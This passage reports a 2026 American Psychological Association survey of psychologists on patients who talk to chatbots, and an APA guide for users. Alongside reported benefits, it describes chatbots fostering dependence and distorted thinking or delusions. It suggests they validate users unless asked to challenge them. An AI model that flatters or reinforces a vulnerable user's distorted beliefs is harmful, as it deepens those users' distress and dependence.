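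Psychologists report both benefits and harms among patients who talk to chatbots. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% saw patients becoming dependent, and 15% saw patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

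At the same time, the association published a guide that advises users to check mental health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies based on established therapies, limit their use, and prompt the AI to challenge their thinking. The last suggestion could work well, but clients have to ask for the challenge they need. A client who is certain that her father wishes she had never been born has little reason to ask a chatbot to argue with her.
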